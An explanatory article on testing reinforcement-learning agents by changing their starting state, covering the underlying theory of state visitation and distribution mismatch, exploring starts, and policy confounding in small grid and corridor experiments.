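# Random starting states as a test of reinforcement-learning agents, and why agents trained from a fixed start get stuck

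## What does it mean to change an agent's starting state?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent may attempt the task millions of times, and in many standard set-ups every attempt begins from the same place. An agent that succeeds may have learned how to reach the goal, or only how to follow one path from one spot. To find out which, a tester can use a random-start test, putting the trained agent somewhere else in the same environment, changing nothing else, and checking whether it still reaches the goal.

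### An agent in a small room

An agent in an empty room, five squares by five, begins in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the top-right one. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. Here that is just the agent's square, so the room has 25 states. An *observation* is what the agent receives, which can be less than the full state. In Frozen Lake, a common practice task on a grid, the observation is a single number for the player's square, according to the *Frozen Lake* documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains much of the field's open-source software.

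An *action* is a choice open to the agent at each step. In the room, the agent can move one square left, right, up or down, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action. For a room this small, the policy can be a table with an entry for every square. Larger problems need a neural network instead.

After each action the environment returns a number, the *reward*. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, gives −1 for every step and +50 for entering the goal. The *return* is the total reward over the whole attempt. The shortest route across the room takes eight moves, so under this rule the best possible return from the corner is 50 − 8 = 42. Many training methods also apply a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward that arrives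 t moves after the first is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, the 50 points that arrive on the eighth move count for about 46.6 at the start. Leike and colleagues scored their environments without discounting, though the agents they trained used a factor of 0.99 internally.

An *episode* is one attempt, from reset to finish. It can end because the agent reached the goal or because it ran into a *time limit*, which Leike and colleagues set at 100 steps. Gymnasium is a widely used software library for such environments. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide for it calls an episode "terminated" if its task has ended and "truncated" if it used up a fixed number of steps. The second kind of ending is a *timeout*, and the distinction affects both learning and scoring.

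The *initial-state distribution* is the probability distribution from which the environment draws the agent's first state in each episode. In the room as described, it puts probability 1 on the bottom-left corner. This is a *fixed start*, a term that also covers distributions that put nearly all their probability on one state. A *random start* is a first state drawn from a broad set, such as the 24 squares other than the goal, each equally likely.

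### Start shift, and why it makes a clean test

The initial-state distribution has a peculiar place in the mathematics. In OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, the probability that a policy π produces a particular episode τ of T steps is

$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and ρ₀ is the initial-state distribution. ρ₀ appears only once, as the first factor. The other factors come from either the rules of the environment (which state follows from which action) or the policy, and they recur at every step.

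A *start shift* changes the front factor and leaves the others alone. Writing p(s₀) for the initial-state distribution, the condition is

$$p_{\text{train}}(s_0) \neq p_{\text{test}}(s_0)$$

while four things stay the same between training and test: the dynamics p(s′ | s, a), where s′ is the next state; the reward for each transition; the way states turn into observations; and the goal. The policy stays the same too, since the agent does no further learning during the test.

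A start shift is a change in the distribution of starting states, p(s₀), so a new sample from the old distribution doesn't count. If the training environment already begins each episode at a random square, testing with a new random seed may start the agent from squares it hasn't started from recently, but p(s₀) is unchanged.

The case for calling this a clean test rests on a property that the standard formalism builds in. The next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. The environment therefore treats an agent that began on the middle square exactly as it treats one that walked there. Let V^π(s) stand for the average return that policy π collects when an episode begins in state s. Nothing in that quantity depends on how often episodes begin in s, so it is the same function in training and in test. The overall score J is its average over the starts, and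 the change in score is

$$J_{\text{test}} - J_{\text{train}} = \sum_{s} \left[ p_{\text{test}}(s) - p_{\text{train}}(s) \right] V^{\pi}(s)$$

Changing an agent's starting state changes only how much weight each starting state gets in the agent's score. The rules, the goal and the camera view stay the same, so they can't explain a collapse in the score. If the score does collapse, the policy was already bad from the new starting states when training ended, but the training score gave those states no weight.

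An agent could still score lower on random starts because some starts are harder than others. Even under perfect play, a square twenty moves from the goal earns less than a square two moves away. The agent's score should therefore be compared with the best return available from each test start, because comparing it with the raw training score can mislead. In the five-by-five room, random starts are easier on average than the fixed one. The goal is about 4.2 moves away, averaged over the 24 possible squares, compared with eight from the corner. A perfect policy would average about 45.8 points on random starts and 42 on the fixed one, so harder starts can't explain a lower average score on the random starts.

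This experiment can be run in the existing MiniGrid collection, which includes almost exactly this room. Farama Foundation's *Empty* page lists it in two forms. In the regular variants the agent always begins in the corner opposite the goal, and in the "Random" variants it begins at a random position. The agent receives a reward of 1 minus a deduction that grows with the number of steps if it succeeds, and 0 if it fails. Training on the regular five-by-five version and testing on the random one is a start shift in the strict sense.

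### The other things a tester could change

Researchers test agents under many kinds of altered conditions and have tended to put them all under one label. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, object that a method can earn the description "robust to distributional shift" after a test of one or two particular disturbances, with the label hiding which ones. Their remedy is to write down a single step of interaction as a product of factors and ask which factor changed:

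$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

Here o is the observation and r is the reward. Each of the five factors is a possible source of change and has a counterpart in the small room.

| Component | Factor | A change to it in the five-by-five room |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | p(s₀) | The agent begins in the middle of the room |
| Observation mechanism | p(o \| s) | The agent's camera shows the room mirrored |
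| Policy implementation | p(a \| s, o) | A cheaper chip rounds the policy's numbers, and some choices flip |
| Transition dynamics | p(s′ \| s, a) | The floor is slippery, and some moves go sideways |
| Reward mechanism | p(r \| s, a, s′) | Each step costs 5 points where it used to cost 1 |

Unlike the other factors, the first one, p(s), counts as a separate source only once per episode. At reset the state is drawn from the initial-state distribution, but at every later step it is the outcome of the step before. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that a difference in the states an agent visits *after* reset is not an initial-state shift. For example, an agent will pass through new squares when learning changes its route, and it will end up in odd corners when the dynamics include a slippery floor.

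They also give a small example of why it helps to set the start by hand instead of inferring a shift from logged data. Suppose an agent begins on the left side of a room with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the true side. Later, it begins on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. The agent's first observation is "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so first observations alone don't reveal that both the start and the camera have changed. The change becomes detectable only when the agent moves and its motion appears mirrored. A tester who places the agent deliberately and leaves the camera alone knows that only the start has changed.

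The taxonomy is a reason to claim less from any one test. Wibowo and colleagues compared published benchmark scores and ran their own grid experiment, in which the start-shift condition moved the agent's starting side from the bottom to the right and left the target and obstacles in place. The ranking of methods varied with the component that changed, so passing a start-shift test does not show that an agent can handle slippery floors. The start may also deserve more attention as a category than it has had. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) likewise sorts methods and tests by which part of the problem they alter. It includes ρ₀ in its formal definition of an environment, but while it has classes for altered rewards, observations, dynamics and policies, it has no separate class for an altered start.

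### Moving the agent versus moving the world

In their taxonomy, Wibowo and colleagues treat any layout or background that the environment fixes at reset as part of the initial state. When a driving agent trained on highways faces roads with roundabouts and tunnels, they classify the change under p(s₀). This is consistent if a state is a complete description of the world, because the description then includes the map, which is in place before the agent's first move. Here, *start shift* has a narrower meaning and covers only changes to the agent's own position, its pose (a robot's joint angles, say) or its progress through the task, such as already holding a key it would normally have to fetch.

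Changing only the agent's starting position, and not the map, makes failure easier to interpret. A new map can require new routes and contain things the agent could not have encountered in training. An agent may fail on it only because it never learned to handle maps in general, which is a lot to expect from training on one map. Moving the agent a few squares avoids this problem because the agent is still on the map where it trained.

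In a well-known contrasting test, the lava world of Leike and colleagues (2017), the agent walks from a start A to a goal G past a lake of lava, using a "bridge" of safe squares. For the test, the designers shifted the bridge one cell up or down at random and left the agent's task unchanged. DeepMind (2017) reported that its trained agent "runs straight into the lava". Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, later gave a text version to four language models with no training on the task. The lava world was the hardest of the robustness environments, and GPT-5-mini averaged about −34 points against a maximum of roughly 40.

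How to classify the moved bridge depends on what counts as the state. If the state is just the agent's square, the dynamics have changed, because a step that used to be safe now ends in lava. If the state is the whole picture, including the lava, the rules are the same and the reset has produced a different picture. Either way, some actions that were correct in training are now fatal in the same squares. Under a start shift, every action that was right during training is still right in the same state, so a policy that fails must be failing because of what it does in states that training didn't prepare it for.

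MiniGrid contains both experiments. Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift* page describes an adaptation of the lava world with two slightly different variants, one for training and one for testing. In both, the agent starts in the top-left corner and the goal is in the top-right. Only the layout of the world changes, which is the reverse of the empty room with random starts.

### Why so many benchmarks begin in one place

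Fixed starts are common in the environments that researchers use to compare algorithms. Frozen Lake puts the player in square 0 at the beginning of every episode. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven environments that simulate bodies in MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics research, and each adds a little random noise to one fixed initial state. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) reports that the PyBullet environments draw each joint angle from the range −0.1 to 0.1, and describes the usual starting distribution in locomotion benchmarks as nearly deterministic. Noise of this size prevents an agent from replaying one memorised sequence of movements exactly, but it does not start an episode with the body halfway through a fall.

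Designers use narrow starts partly because agents tend to learn faster from them. Reda and colleagues widened the range of starting poses for four simulated bodies without changing the physics, and in most cases the agents learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. They explain that a narrow start lets the agent learn to act in one small region, whereas a wide start repeatedly places it in unrelated parts of the state space before it is competent in any of them. Convenience is probably another reason. A common starting point removes one source of luck when a benchmark compares algorithms. Many tasks also have a natural beginning, such as the first screen of a game or a robot standing upright, so a designer may never have thought of the start as a choice. Reda and colleagues remark that its effect on training is often neglected.

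Some benchmarks vary the start, but not always independently of the goal. Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze* page lists variants of a task in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. Some have a fixed starting position and random goals, while in others both are random. The simplest Room tasks in MiniHack, a collection built on the dungeon game NetHack, fix the start and the goal, while the "Random" versions randomise both. An agent trained on the fixed room and tested on the random one therefore faces a new start and a new goal at once. If it fails, the score alone doesn't show whether it was lost or was heading for where the goal used to be.

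## Why can a policy be optimal from one start and useless from another?

Training adjusts a policy to raise its average return from the training start. That average depends only on what the policy does in the states it visits, which becomes clear when the average is written as a sum over states. Let

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi,\ s_0 \sim p_{\text{train}})$$

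Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, call this the discounted state visitation distribution. It is the share of its time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A state that the policy never reaches from its training start has a share of zero. Writing r(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in state s, the training objective is

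$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s} d^{\pi}(s)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

States that π never visits drop out of this sum. This doesn't yet prove that the policy's behaviour there is irrelevant, because the weights d also depend on the policy. To complete the proof, suppose a second policy π′ agrees with π in every state that π visits and acts arbitrarily elsewhere.

1. At step 0, both policies begin from the same distribution, p_train.
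2. If their state distributions match at step t, they match at step t + 1. Every state with positive probability at step t is one that π visits, so both policies choose actions there with the same probabilities, and the environment responds by the same rules.
3. The distributions therefore match at every step, which gives d^π′ = d^π. The terms with positive weight are identical and the rest are zero, so J_train(π′) = J_train(π).

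Suppose a policy π is optimal from the training start. Any policy π′ that takes the same actions as π in the states π visits from that start is also optimal from there, even if π′ takes the worst available action in every other state.

Gradient-based training also fails to improve a policy's actions in states the policy never reaches. For a policy stored as a table of action probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues give the derivative of the objective with respect to π(a | s) as d^π(s) Q^π(s, a)/(1 − γ), where Q^π(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. If π never reaches s, d^π(s) is zero, so the derivative is zero and training leaves the action probabilities in s unchanged.

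Some policy is optimal from every start at once, a theorem that Agarwal and colleagues credit to Bellman and Dreyfus, so doing well from one start need not conflict with doing well from others. But the training score can't distinguish that policy from the others that tie with it. A conflict can arise when the policy has to come from a restricted class, such as networks too small to represent the best action everywhere.

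### Twenty untrained cells

This example again uses a five-by-five room, but with the goal in the bottom-right corner. Each cell is labeled (x, y), counting columns from the left and rows from the bottom, so the start is (0,0) and the goal is (4,0). The agent's table holds an estimated value for each action in each cell, all zero at first. At test time the agent follows a *greedy policy*, which always takes the action with the highest value, and it breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, "up".

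Suppose training has made "right" the best entry in the four cells along row 0 and left the other 20 cells at their initial zeros. The greedy policy is then:

```
↑  ↑  ↑  ↑  ↑
↑  ↑  ↑  ↑  ↑
↑  ↑  ↑  ↑  ↑
↑  ↑  ↑  ↑  ↑
→  →  →  →  G
```

From (0,0) the agent reaches the goal in four moves every time, and no policy can do better. From a uniformly random non-goal cell it succeeds in 4 cases out of 24, or 16.7%. In the other 20 it climbs to the top row and pushes against the wall until the episode ends. (How many points that costs depends on the time limit and the charge per step.)

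The 16.7% depends heavily on the order of the action list. If "down" were listed first, the agent would succeed from all 24 cells with the same table, because it would move down from each untrained cell to row 0 or straight into the goal. It would then pass the random-start test without having learned anything more.

The 20 cells above row 0 have four possible actions each, so there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to fill them in. All of them are optimal from (0,0), but the matrix-tree theorem from graph theory shows that only 108,435,745, about one in 10,000, reach the goal from every cell. Training doesn't pick among the 1.1 trillion at random, so that fraction doesn't predict how often training will produce such a policy. The result depends on the initial values, the tie-breaking rule, the form of the policy and what the agent happened to try, none of which are part of the objective.

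### What a neural network does in unvisited states

A neural network computes its output for every state from shared parameters, so an update made in row 0 also changes the output in the other 20 cells, which a table would leave at their initial zeros. These extrapolated values may be right or wrong. A network that extends "right" to the whole room would send the agent into the right-hand wall from every upper row, and the success rate would still be 16.7%. If the goal filled the entire right-hand column, the same policy would be optimal from every start.

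*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) analyzes when extrapolation succeeds in a setting simple enough for proofs. The state x is a list of D numbers that evolves by x_h = A x_{h−1} + B u_{h−1}. The controller picks u = Kx, and the cost is the sum of squared distances from zero over H steps. When the training starts don't span all D dimensions, infinitely many matrices K achieve the lowest possible training cost. These matrices agree on the training starts but can differ arbitrarily in directions those starts don't span.

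Gradient training nevertheless settles on one K, and which one depends on where the system went during training. Razin and colleagues prove that if K begins at zero, the trained controller still outputs exactly zero in any direction perpendicular to every state it encountered. In an "identity" system, where the state stays put unless the controller moves it, training never leaves the span of its starts and there is no extrapolation at all. In a "shift" system, which turns each coordinate direction into the next, a single training start leads through all of them. The trained controller's error on unseen starts, relative to that of a controller that does nothing there, is then at most

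$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

With five dimensions, this comes to 0.64 for episodes of 5 steps and about 0.03 for episodes of 45.

The same pattern appeared with neural networks controlling a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadcopter. An untrained network outputs almost no control, so early in training both systems fell, and the networks learned from the low states they fell through. They then handled unseen starts below the training starts almost perfectly. A good training score did not guarantee this. Razin and colleagues also built controllers that did well from the training starts but badly from the unseen ones, by adding a wrong target for the unseen starts to the training objective.

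An agent that learns only from a narrow set of demonstrations misses most of this accidental experience. In *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025) tested several methods in a maze where a narrow passage between lava pits joins two large regions. One method, which learned only from expert demonstrations, performed well from the usual starts but much worse from a different set. Mehra and colleagues attributed the drop to the demonstrations, which covered only the states that a good policy reaches from the usual starts.

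### How far exploration noise reaches

The grid example is idealised because agents seldom follow their greedy policy exactly during training. A common rule is to take a random action with some small probability ε. With ε = 0.1 spread evenly over four actions, the agent in row 0 makes a random "up" move with probability 0.025 at each step, so it strays into row 1 in about one episode in ten. Over many episodes, this gives it plenty of experience to learn the way back. In a room of 25 cells, the agent would probably reach every cell anyway by moving at random early in training.

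Coverage falls quickly with distance from the agent's path, though. Once the agent has learned to step back down from rows 1 to 3, it needs four consecutive random "up" moves to get from row 0 to row 4, which has a probability of 0.025⁴, or about 1 in 2.6 million. Exploration noise therefore tends to protect an agent against small displacements from its path much better than against large ones.

The zero-visitation proof doesn't apply to a noisy policy. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) points out that a policy with some randomness in every choice reaches every reachable state with positive probability. But that probability can be too small to matter. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) describe a row of n states in which two actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards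 it. An agent choosing uniformly at random needs 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal, which is more than 10¹⁵ for n = 50. Agarwal and colleagues prove a related result that holds even when the gradient is computed exactly. On a chain with its only reward at the far end, a policy can take every action with reasonable probability and still have a gradient that shrinks exponentially with the chain's length, while its return is far below optimal.

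### Exploring starts

If the agent won't walk to the neglected states, the environment can place it there. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto attach this idea to a method called Monte Carlo Exploring Starts. The algorithm runs whole episodes, estimates the value of each action in each state by averaging the returns that followed it, and makes the policy greedy with respect to those averages. A greedy policy tries only one action per state, so without help some state–action pairs would never receive an estimate. Under the *exploring-starts* condition, each episode begins with a randomly drawn state and a randomly drawn first action, and every pair has a positive probability:

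$$\sigma(s,a) > 0 \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

After that first action, the agent follows its current policy. In the grid, the condition covers 24 × 4 = 96 cell-action pairs, so in each of the 20 upper cells the agent would have more than the initial zeros on which to base its choice.

The condition ensures coverage, but for decades no one knew whether it also ensures that the algorithm finds an optimal policy. Sutton and Barto called this "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning". In *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026) largely settled the question with counterexamples in which the algorithm fails to find one. The smaller counterexample has three states and two actions, "move" with a reward of 1 and "stay" with a reward of 0, so the best policy is always to move. One start in ten is uniformly random, and the algorithm's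 current estimates determine how the rest are drawn. When the algorithm updated only the first state-action pair of each episode, 99.6% of simulated runs from one initial setting converged to a point where the two actions tied, below the optimal value.

The cause is an interaction between starts and step sizes. Plain averaging gives a larger step to whichever action has had fewer updates. In this example that was "stay", whose estimate kept catching up whenever the estimate for "move" rose above it. For the version of the algorithm that updates every state-action pair an episode visits, Oliviers and Vinnicombe built a 13-state loop. Their evidence for that version comes from simulation. Of the runs that stayed trapped for a billion steps, all those they continued were still trapped at a trillion.

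These counterexamples depend on start distributions that shift with the estimates. Earlier proofs had shown that learning reaches the optimum when starts are uniform over all state-action pairs, the step size is common to all pairs, and only the first pair of each episode is updated. Oliviers and Vinnicombe also prove convergence for this kind of update under non-uniform starts, provided that the step size is divided by the probability of choosing the first action in its state. Exploring starts can supply missing experience, but reaching the optimum still depends on how the learning rule uses that experience.

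### The distribution mismatch coefficient

Visitation is a matter of degree, and policy-gradient theory has a number for it. The *distribution mismatch coefficient* compares the states that an optimal policy π* would visit from the test starts with the states in which training episodes begin:

$$D_\infty = \max_{s}\ \frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\text{test}}(s)}{p_{\text{train}}(s)}$$

The subscript on d means that episodes begin from p_test. The coefficient is large if an optimal policy would spend much of its time in a state where training rarely begins, and infinite if training never begins there.

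What it bounds is the shortfall at test time. Define the *advantage* A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the gain from taking action a once in state s and then going back to π. Let ε (no longer the exploration rate) be the average of the largest available advantage over the states that π visits from its training starts. When ε is near zero, training has almost nothing left to improve. Kakade and Langford prove that the gap between two policies equals the average advantage over the states that the *better* policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. Applied to π and π*, this gives

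$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi^*}_{\text{test}}(s)\max_a A^{\pi}(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_\infty$$

Training made the advantages small on average over the states that π visits, but the test requires them to be small over the states that π* visits. The last step therefore multiplies the bound by the largest ratio between the two policies' visitation frequencies. The bound also has a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), because a policy's visitation of a state is at least 1 − γ times the probability of starting there.

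In the grid, with all training starts at (0,0), the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee for the other 20 cells. The coefficient is infinite even for a test from (0,0), where the agent is perfect, because the best path passes through (1,0) and no training episode begins there. An infinite coefficient therefore means that the bound gives no guarantee, but the agent may still succeed. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) gives a general bound under which the coefficient could be at most 25, the number of states, if training starts were uniform over all 25 cells.

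*A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023) notes that a guarantee for a start distribution covering every state carries over to a narrower one, with the error bound multiplied by a scaling factor. For the grid the factor is 25, so an agent whose average shortfall over uniform starts is 0.01 points can fall short by at most 0.25 points from (0,0). A small shortfall from (0,0) puts no comparable limit on the average shortfall over uniform starts.

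The coefficient also affects how long training may take. For one basic gradient method, Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on the number of updates that grows with the square of D_∞, so a tenfold increase in D_∞ makes the bound a hundred times larger. Another method, the natural policy gradient, rescales each update in a way that cancels the visitation weights, and its bound doesn't contain D_∞. That result assumes exact advantages in every reachable state, including those the agent almost never enters. When the agent has to approximate the advantages, D_∞ multiplies the approximation error in the bound.

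## What shortcuts does an agent learn from repeating one path?

In the grid example, the agent failed in the 20 upper cells because training had left their values at zero. A neural network can also fail in situations it handled correctly earlier in training. If an agent keeps following one path, some of its inputs become redundant there, and the network may stop using them. Those inputs matter again as soon as something moves the agent off the path.

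Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named this problem *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*. An agent that keeps following one policy sees correlations that exist only because of that policy, and it learns to rely on them. In their informal example, an office robot fetches coffee and makes copies. The shortest route to the coffee machine avoids the printer room, so the robot normally enters that room only to make copies. When something blocks the corridor, the robot takes the longer route through the printer room and comes back with a copy instead of the coffee.

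### A key and a door

Suau and colleagues built three small environments to produce the effect. In one of them, Key2Door, the test is a start shift in the strict sense. The agent has to collect a key near the beginning of a corridor and then open a door at the far end. Training episodes always begin at the first cell and evaluation episodes always begin at the second-to-last, both without the key. The agent observes its location but not the key, so it needs its past locations to work out whether it has collected the key. The shortcut is to assume it has the key whenever it is near the door.

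A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), makes the shortcut easier to analyse by letting the agent observe whether it has the key. The agent also observes its location in the corridor, which now has seven locations, numbered 0 to 6. Training begins at location 2 and the test at location 6, next to the door. Reaching the door earns a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that starts at location 6 should therefore go left and fetch the key.

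When the agent moves at random from the training start, it has the key on 83.2% of its visits to location 6. When it takes the best action 90% of the time, this rises to 99.9%. The bit that shows whether the agent has the key is then almost useless for predicting what happens at location 6, and "move right at location 6" is almost always correct. The correlation between location and key grew because the policy improved, while the environment's rules stayed the same.

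### When can an agent safely ignore a variable?

Suau and colleagues describe a state s as a list of variables, such as the agent's location and whether it has the key. A *state representation* Φ keeps some of these variables and drops the rest. Write {s}^Φ for the set of all states whose kept variables have the same values as in s. The representation is *Markov* if the kept variables predict the reward, and their own next values, as well as the full state does:

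$$R(s,a) = R(\Phi(s),a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'' \in \{s'\}^{\Phi}} p(s''\mid s,a) = \Pr(\Phi(s')\mid \Phi(s),a)$$

These equations must hold for every pair of states s and s′ and every action a. In Key2Door, location and key together are Markov. Location alone isn't, because moving right from location 6 can give a reward of 1 or 0. A Markov representation is *minimal* if dropping any variable stops it from being Markov.

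A *π-Markov* representation has to satisfy the same equations only along the paths of one policy π:

$$R(s,a) = R^{\pi}(\Phi^{\pi}(s),a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'' \in \{s'\}^{\Phi}_{\pi}} p(s''\mid s,a) = \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\Phi^{\pi}(s')\mid \Phi^{\pi}(s),a)$$

Here s and s′ must be states that π visits, a must be an action that π sometimes takes in s, and the superscript π restricts the rewards and probabilities to visited states. Under the best policy, an agent at location 3 or beyond always has the key, so location alone is π-Markov in that part of the corridor.

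The formal test for confounding uses the *do-operator* from causal inference, which distinguishes observing a value from setting it. The expression do(Φ(s)) means that someone sets the kept variables from outside and then considers every state with those values, whether or not π visits it. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some states and some action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

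or

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\Phi(s')\mid\Phi(s),a) \neq \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\Phi(s')\mid\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

Moving right from location 6 gives a reward of 1 if the best policy brought the agent there, but may give 0 if a tester put it there. A random-start test is thus a physical version of the do-operator, since it sets the agent's location directly instead of letting the policy determine it.

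By Theorem 1 of *Bad Habits*, π confounds a π-Markov representation if, in some state, that representation needs only a strict subset of the variables in a minimal Markov representation. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, the smaller set of variables would predict rewards and transitions correctly in every state that shares their values, including states π never visits. The smaller representation would then be Markov, so the larger one would not be minimal.

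The theorem doesn't prove that training will produce a confounded representation, since a network can keep using the key bit even when location alone is enough. Suau and colleagues expect the risk to be highest when a network can merge states and its training data come from a narrow set of paths. A table has a separate entry for every state, so it can't drop a variable in this way, although some entries can still be untrained.

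### Counting steps instead of looking

An agent can also learn to rely on a variable it doesn't need. In another example by Suau and colleagues, called "Watch the Time", the agent crosses a grid while avoiding penalty cells, and it observes both its location and the number of steps so far. Because the start is fixed and each move always has the same result, the step number determines the location once the policy is fixed too. The agent can then choose every action from the step number alone. If a tester moved such an agent to another cell, it would still make the same sequence of moves.

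Robots can learn to rely on elapsed time in this way. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) tested policies that control a robot using camera images, a written instruction and a memory of earlier images. In one simulated task, the robot had to move a cube to a target a given number of times and then press a button. Two five-second pauses, with the scene unchanged, cut its successes from 47 to 16 out of 50. Keeping images from the pauses out of the robot's memory brought successes back to within three episodes of the original level. Without any pauses, speeding up the memory's time stamps by half cut successes to 18, and the robot pressed the button too early in every failure.

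This isn't policy confounding in the strict sense, because the robot learned from demonstrations. The demonstrators' steady pace, not the robot's own behaviour, made elapsed time a good guide to progress. Still, the experiment suggests that removing time stamps may not be enough. Zhang and An trained a policy without them, and pauses still cut its successes to 21 out of 50, because images from the pause took up space in a memory that sampled at regular intervals.

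### Two tests that push the agent off its path

In Frozen T-Maze, the agent receives a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The signal appears only at the start, but the agent doesn't need to remember it if it learns to move up after green and down after purple, and then follows a separate path for each colour. From the second step on, the agent's location shows which signal it received, so forgetting the signal doesn't reduce its return.

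The evaluation version has a patch of ice in the middle, which slides the agent between the upper and lower paths. An agent that saw green can therefore end up on the purple path. If it goes by location alone, it continues to the purple goal and loses a point. Whether the agent can use this shortcut depends on which of several equally good routes it has settled on. If its routes to the two goals overlap, its location in the shared cells doesn't reveal which signal it saw.

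Diversion shows that the problem doesn't require memory. The agent crosses a grid with two rows and seven columns, and at every step it observes its full position as eight binary digits, seven for the column and one for the row. The best route stays in the top row, so the row digit never changes and the agent can ignore it. In the evaluation version, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row, where it needs different actions.

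The ice and the sign change the dynamics, so these two tests aren't start shifts. Suau and colleagues use them only to force a detour, and every detour was also possible in the training version. Key2Door forces a detour without changing the dynamics.

### What happened in training

Suau and colleagues trained agents with two standard methods and averaged the results over ten random seeds. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is *on-policy*, meaning each round of updates uses only data that the current policy has just collected. DQN (deep Q-network) is *off-policy*. It learns from random samples of past experiences stored in a *replay buffer*, so a single update can mix data from many earlier policies.

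In all three environments, PPO's return on the evaluation version rose at first, along with its training return, then fell as the agent committed to one path. DQN with a buffer of 100,000 experiences performed optimally on both versions long after it had settled on the best policy. PPO's decline is hard to explain by untrained states alone, since the agent had earlier been improving on the evaluation version. Because of this decline, an agent can do better on a test halfway through training than on the same test at the end.

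To test whether PPO's network used the signal in Frozen T-Maze, the researchers gave it the same ten past observations twice, switching the signal from green to purple the second time. They then measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect in the top-right cell. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared and the effect at the start of the maze had grown, so the agent had learned to use the signal near the goal and then stopped.

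The size of the replay buffer also mattered in all three environments. With a buffer of 10,000 experiences, DQN's evaluation return in Frozen T-Maze declined, as PPO's had. DQN's rate of random exploration fell to zero over the first 20,000 steps, and a full buffer discards its oldest experiences first. By step 30,000, the small buffer had lost everything from the exploration phase, whereas the large one would keep all of it until step 100,000. In Frozen T-Maze, the small buffer was enough if DQN kept taking random actions 10% of the time.

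PPO also kept its evaluation return in Frozen T-Maze when random actions replaced 20% of its own. Added randomness helped in Diversion too, but not in Key2Door, probably because the agent has to stray further there. A couple of random moves can take it from one path to the other in Frozen T-Maze, but in Key2Door it has to walk most of the corridor without the key. In the two-action version of Key2Door, half of the random actions would be the best one, so an otherwise perfect agent would still take the best action 90% of the time. At that rate, it would lack the key on fewer than one in a thousand visits to location 6.

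The failure in the original Key2Door experiment may come partly from unfamiliar input and not from a learned shortcut. Every history in training began at the first cell, so the network had never been trained on one that began beside the door. Suau's version with the visible key largely removes this problem, because the agent observes "location 6, no key" on about one in six visits to that location while it is still moving at random.

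### The same start, with and without the failure

Suau's follow-up suggests that PPO's failures may come from a common implementation detail. Policy-gradient training changes the probability of each action the agent tries in proportion to a weight. One possible weight is the action's value Q, the return that follows it. Moving right from location 6 has a Q of 1 with the key and 0 without it. A weight of 0 leaves the probability unchanged, so walking to the door without the key does not itself make the agent less likely to do it again.

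The other common weight is the advantage, which subtracts the average return. For an agent that goes by location alone, this is an average over all its visits to location 6, with and without the key. Suau calculated the result for policies of increasing quality:

| Probability of the best action | Visits to location 6 with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
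|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 93.1% | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 99.7% | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

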